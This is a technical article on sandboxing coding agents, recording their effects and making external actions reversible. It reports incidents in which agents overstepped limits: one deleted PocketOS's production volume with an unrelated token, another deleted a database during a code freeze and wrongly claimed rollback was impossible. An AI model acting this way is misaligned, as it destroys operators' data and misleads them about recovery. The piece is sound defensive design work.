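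Windows had no built-in sandbox that suited Codex, so OpenAI had to build one. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI rejected three existing tools. AppContainer suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs aren't. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Integrity labels would have opened the project to every low-trust program on the computer.

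OpenAI's engineers first built a Windows sandbox that needed no administrator rights. It restricted file writes well, but programs could ignore its network restrictions. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and blocks the network with firewall rules, so developers without administrator rights need an administrator to approve the setup. GitHub now also offers local sandboxing for Copilot on Windows, but only on recent builds of Windows 11.

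### When the sandbox changes the result

A blocked command produces an error, but a test that runs and gives a different result inside the sandbox can mislead a verifier. Such tests are one possible explanation for the different failure counts in System F's two sandboxes.

Suppose `test_orders` needs a database on the developer's computer, and the agent edits unrelated code:

| | Inside the sandbox | Outside |
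|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | fails | passes |
| After the edit | fails | passes |

Suppose a test fails inside the sandbox and passes outside it, with or without the agent's edit. If the harness records the baseline inside and the final result outside, the edit will seem to have fixed the test. If the harness does the reverse, the edit will seem to have broken the test, and the agent may start changing code that works. The harness should therefore run both versions in the same place. If a test has to run outside after the edit, it should also run outside on the baseline.

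The sandbox itself can also change the workspace. Codex's Windows sandbox adds permissions to the user's real folders during setup. On Linux, Claude Code creates temporary empty files to protect settings files that don't exist yet, and these remain if something kills the session before cleanup. A verifier could mistake either change for the agent's work. Recording the baseline after sandbox setup prevents this for the permissions, and a list of known placeholder files helps the verifier recognize the leftover files.

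### Recording a run outside the sandbox

Suppose an agent in Claude Code needs to run `docker compose up`, which starts a project's containers. The sandbox can't run it, and the team doesn't want to set up a virtual machine. The harness can still keep a useful record:

1. Before the run, it saves a baseline with the contents and hashes of the project's files, and hashes for any other folders the command is likely to change.
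2. It writes down the reason for the exception: the exact command, the error inside the sandbox, and the person, rule or model that approved the run.
3. It copies the baseline and any important data to another machine or account that the command can't write to.
4. After the run, it hashes the same folders again. The differences are the delta.

The delta covers only the folders on the list, so in this example it would probably miss the containers' databases, which Docker often stores outside the project. The databases need a separate backup before the run.

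Recording the reason for an exception also helps a team see when the exception is no longer needed. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. A team that recorded "no sandbox on Windows" as its reason would know to withdraw the exception once Codex added a Windows sandbox.

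## A production database deleted by one API call, and other effects a file snapshot cannot undo

When a team runs a command outside the sandbox, it can still hash the folders the command changes, but it can't hash what the command changes on another company's server. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent made a single API call that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Such a call changes no project files, so restoring a file snapshot could not have brought the database back.

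### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which here means a test version of the service. It ran into a credential that did not match.
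2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk at the provider.
3. It looked for an API token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

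The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and helped the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This account fits the events, but a model's explanation after the fact is not a record of why it acted.

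Railway later recovered the data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. These accounts supersede Techzine's report that some of the data was lost for good. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from there.

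Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they can't, so each one works like an administrator's password. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but this one covered the whole account, and the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a request can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that allows domain changes and forbids deletions. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But if Crane needed to manage production domains, even a narrower token might have been able to delete the production volume.

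Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and after the incident Railway added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. That would have been enough here because Crane noticed immediately. However, a delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that discovered the loss on Monday morning would be too late. Railway's *Backups* documentation page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions a similar case on Amazon's RDS service, where an agent deleted a database along with its snapshots.

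### What an agent says about recovery

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden any changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

In both the PocketOS and Replit incidents, the person affected believed for a while that the data was gone, although a copy existed. A team should therefore test a restore before it gives an agent access to a database. After a loss, the team should ask the provider what copies exist rather than rely on the agent's answer.

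### Which effects can wait

It matters whether the harness can hold an external effect until someone accepts it, and whether a compensating action can offset it afterwards.

| Effect | Can it wait? | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cloud volume | yes | restore an independent backup, if there is one |
| Charging a card | usually | refund |
| Booking a hotel room | not if the agent needs the confirmation for its next step | cancel, perhaps for a fee |
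| Sending an email | yes | none, since a correction doesn't unsend the first message |
| Sending a secret key to an outside server | yes, if the harness recognises the key | replace the key, which stops later use but doesn't undo earlier use |

Once an email has been sent or a key has leaked, the harness can't delay it or fully offset the effects, so it has to act beforehand. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the provider's design. Volume deletions through Railway's API could not be undone until Railway changed the API, and now they can be undone for 48 hours.

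### Holding effects until commit

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that sorts effects, before they happen, by whether it can undo them. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The runtime makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and notifies the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the runtime cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

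Atomix also has to decide when a transaction can commit if several agents change the same booking. Each transaction T has a sequence number e(T), and each resource r has a *frontier*, which shows how far earlier work on that resource has finished. T can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

Suppose transactions 7 and 8 involve the same hotel booking. Transaction 8 has to wait until 7 has committed or aborted. If 7 changes something that 8 has already read, 8 aborts and tries again, so its email never confirms an outdated booking.

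The researchers tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, 100 for each of five reasons to abort, such as a failed tool or a timeout.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled as the wrong kind of effect | 300 |

Each method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Compensation failed every time for four of the five reasons and never for the fifth, so the 500 trials are little more informative than five. The last row is the most useful because it shows that the protection depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for the email tool, while Atomix needed 17.

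Atomix had no clear advantage over checkpoints in ordinary recovery. When 30 percent of tool calls failed in a customer-service benchmark, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16. The main reasons to use Atomix are therefore effects that cannot be undone and agents that work at the same time.

*Cordon* also holds external effects in an *outbox* that stores each one's destination, contents and approval status, and it records where the contents came from. If an agent reads a log that contains a secret key and drafts a message to the team summarising the log, a filter that searches for the exact key may miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon can still block the message because it traces the contents back to the log.

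Cordon's designers tested it on 45 workflows with risky effects, including leaks and mass deletions. A plain agent let all 45 effects through. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the designers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that its rules work as intended but doesn't show how many real accidents it would prevent. When a user approved every action Cordon held, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 for the plain agent.

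Both systems can act only on requests they intercept. Atomix covers only calls that go through its adapters, so the `curl` command that deleted PocketOS's volume would have bypassed it if the agent had an ordinary shell. Cordon blocks network access from shell commands by default but can allow particular servers. The default would have stopped the deletion unless PocketOS had allowed Railway's server for domain changes. A GraphQL API like Railway's receives different kinds of request at one address, so the harness has to inspect the request itself to distinguish a domain change from a volume deletion, which a list of allowed servers can't do.

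### Repairs that have to take effect immediately

An agent that repairs a failing service often can't wait for acceptance, because it has to see whether the repair works. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows only actions that the system can undo. It refuses other actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Before each change, it saves the old state of the affected resource on a stack, and if the repair fails, it restores those states in reverse order.

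To decide whether to keep a repair, STRATUS measures the severity of the failure before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. STRATUS commits the repair if the severity has not risen, and otherwise undoes it. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while part of the service is off, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. When the agent installs a faulty version, the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state.

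The researchers tested the value of undoing failed attempts on 13 simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o:

| Method | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, with an undo after each failure | 9 of 13 |

Retrying without an undo helped with only one more failure, apparently because unsuccessful repairs made the system harder to fix. The test used only 13 cases and GPT-4o, now an old model, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the undo matters. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

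STRATUS assumes that its undo restores the earlier state exactly. Undo works best for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, because Kubernetes keeps a description of each resource. But restoring the description of a deleted database would recreate the database without its rows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and effects on outside systems may need more than this kind of undo.

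The severity score also misses some damage, such as the deletion of an old backup, which raises no alert and breaks no service guarantee. STRATUS would have to catch the deletion through its rules about which actions have an undo. A record of which volumes and backups existed before and after the repair would also reveal it.

### A schema migration

A *schema migration* changes the structure of a database, such as its tables and columns. Suppose an agent has to change how a rental company stores prices, from euros in a column called `total` to whole cents in a new column, `total_cents`. It writes this script:

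```
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE bookings ADD COLUMN total_cents integer;
UPDATE bookings SET total_cents = round(total) * 100;
SELECT count(*) FROM bookings
  WHERE total_cents <> total * 100;
ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN total;
```

The third line wrongly rounds to whole euros before converting to cents. A booking of €89.60 becomes 9,000 cents instead of 8,960, and one of €120.40 becomes 12,000 instead of 12,040. The sum is 21,000 cents either way, so comparing only the sums would miss both errors. The `SELECT` command finds them by comparing the rows one by one.

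What the harness can do next depends on the database program:

| Step | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| Add `total_cents` | provisional | permanent immediately |
| Fill it with wrong values | provisional | permanent immediately, with the default settings |
| Drop `total` | provisional | permanent immediately |
| `ROLLBACK` | restores the original table | changes nothing |

PostgreSQL can include most schema changes in a transaction, so rolling back removes the new column and restores the old one. Exceptions include creating a database. MySQL commits the open transaction whenever a script alters a table, so if the script finishes on MySQL, the exact prices survive only in a backup.

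A team using MySQL therefore needs to test the migration on a clone:

1. Copy the database to a separate server, with credentials that work only there.
2. Record the baseline, including the structure of the tables and the number of rows in each.
3. Run the migration on the clone, compare the rows and run the application's tests.
4. Make a fresh, independent backup of the production database.
5. Run the accepted script on production, and repeat the row comparison before dropping the old column.

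The comparison in step 5 is necessary because the production database may contain bookings that were not in the clone. The clone holds real customer data, so the agent's sandbox should have no open internet access. On Railway, a user can restore a backup only into the same project and environment, so the clone would have to be made with the database's own export tool.

A clone is often better for PostgreSQL too. Altering a table usually locks it until the transaction ends, so a ten-minute test on the production database could stop customers from booking for ten minutes.

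Rolling back gets harder once people use the new structure. If the team makes a backup at 10:00 and finds a fault at 11:00, restoring the backup loses an hour of bookings. A compensating migration could recreate `total` by dividing `total_cents` by 100, but only if the values in `total_cents` are correct. Keeping the old column for a few weeks is safer, although the application must then write to both columns. PocketOS probably faced a similar problem when Railway recovered its database, because its customers had been using the three-month-old copy in the meantime.

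### Predicted and observed deltas

Cloud systems are often too large to clone, but some tools can predict what a change will do. Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool, compares a description of the desired servers and databases with its record of what exists, then lists what it would create, change or delete. Railway's dashboard lets users review a similar list before they deploy. Kubernetes can check a command without carrying it out, and STRATUS tells its agents to use this check where possible.

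Such a plan is a *predicted delta*. A verifier also needs the observed delta, from records of the real system before and after the change. Comparing the two gives two lists:

unexpected changes = observed delta − predicted delta

missing changes = predicted delta − observed delta

Here, the minus sign means removing every item that appears in both. Suppose the plan contains one new domain and one larger server. Afterwards, both changes are there, but a volume has disappeared. The missing volume goes on the first list, and somebody should investigate before accepting the change.

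The two deltas can differ for several reasons. Someone else may change the system after the tool makes the plan, or the tool may fail halfway through. Some values, such as a new server's address, don't exist until the provider creates the server. A plan also covers only changes made through its own tool. Railway's list of pending changes could not have shown Crane the deletion beforehand, because the agent called the API directly.

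Even an accurate plan may list the deletion of a volume the same way whether the volume is empty or holds every booking. The harness should therefore add the size of the data and the time of the last write to any deletion in the plan. Terraform can save a plan and later reject it if Terraform's record of the system has changed. This gives an approval some of the protection that a snapshot digest gives a verification receipt.

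### Calls sent twice

Restoring an agent can cause an external effect. Suppose the harness makes a checkpoint at 9:59, the agent pays an invoice at 10:00, and the harness restores the checkpoint at 10:01. The restored agent has no memory of the payment, so it pays again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports repeated effects in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

The same thing can happen without a restore if the server makes the payment but its reply gets lost. An *idempotency key* prevents the second payment if the server supports it. The agent's harness attaches a unique identifier, such as `invoice-481-payment`, to the request. The server stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

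*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks with two small open models by dropping the server's reply after the server had carried out a request. Retrying the request caused duplicate effects in 53 percent of trials. Adding idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, reduced this only to 45 percent, because only three of the 12 tasks used a server that recognised the keys. Those three tasks had no duplicates. On five tasks whose servers had no protection against duplicates, the agents caused one in all 400 trials with keys attached.

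In one task, a schema migration on SQLite, a small database program, caused no duplicates even without keys because a rule in the database rejected the second attempt. A migration can provide this protection by recording its identifier in a table that allows each identifier only once.

The harness has to reuse the same key when it repeats a payment after a restore. If it generates a new random key, the server will treat the repeated payment as a new one. Deriving the key from the request's contents, as Sah and colleagues did, fails if the restored agent words the payment note differently. It is safer to derive the key from the task and the step, and to store it outside the state that the harness restores. If the same key then arrives with a different amount, the server should reject the request.

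For a server without keys, the harness should check whether the first request succeeded before it sends another. If it can't find out, a person should decide. Similarly, after a crash, Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through.

### When nobody can isolate the action

Some changes have to happen on the real system, such as a production database or a physical device that nobody can copy. The harness then needs other protections, and PocketOS lacked the three most important ones.

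The agent should have a token that covers only the operation, environment and resource its task needs. The harness should also keep other tokens out of the files the agent can read, since the agent at PocketOS found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. If a provider can't limit a token by operation, the harness can hold the token and forward only permitted requests. An agent that manages domains could then send a domain change but not `volumeDelete`, even though the token allows both.

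Jarmak's rule that an agent's credentials must give it no power over recovery material also applies to backups. A copy with a different provider or under a separate account meets this requirement, but a backup that is deleted along with its volume does not. The backup also needs to be recent. PocketOS's surviving copy was three months old. A daily backup would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, and an extra one just before a risky change would have limited it further.

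**Approval of the exact action.** A general permission to "fix the staging credentials" should not cover deleting a volume. Crane wants destructive requests to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The harness should look up the details for that message, because the agent may be wrong about them, as it was at PocketOS. A useful request might have read:

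- **Action:** delete volume `3d2c42fb`
- **Environment:** production
- **Contents:** the live bookings database
- **Also deleted:** all backups of this volume
- **Undo:** none

A person who saw "production" and "Undo: none" during a staging task would very likely have refused. The approval should apply only to that request and expire soon afterwards, as Cordon's approvals do. If the agent changes anything in the request, such as the volume ID, the harness should ask again.
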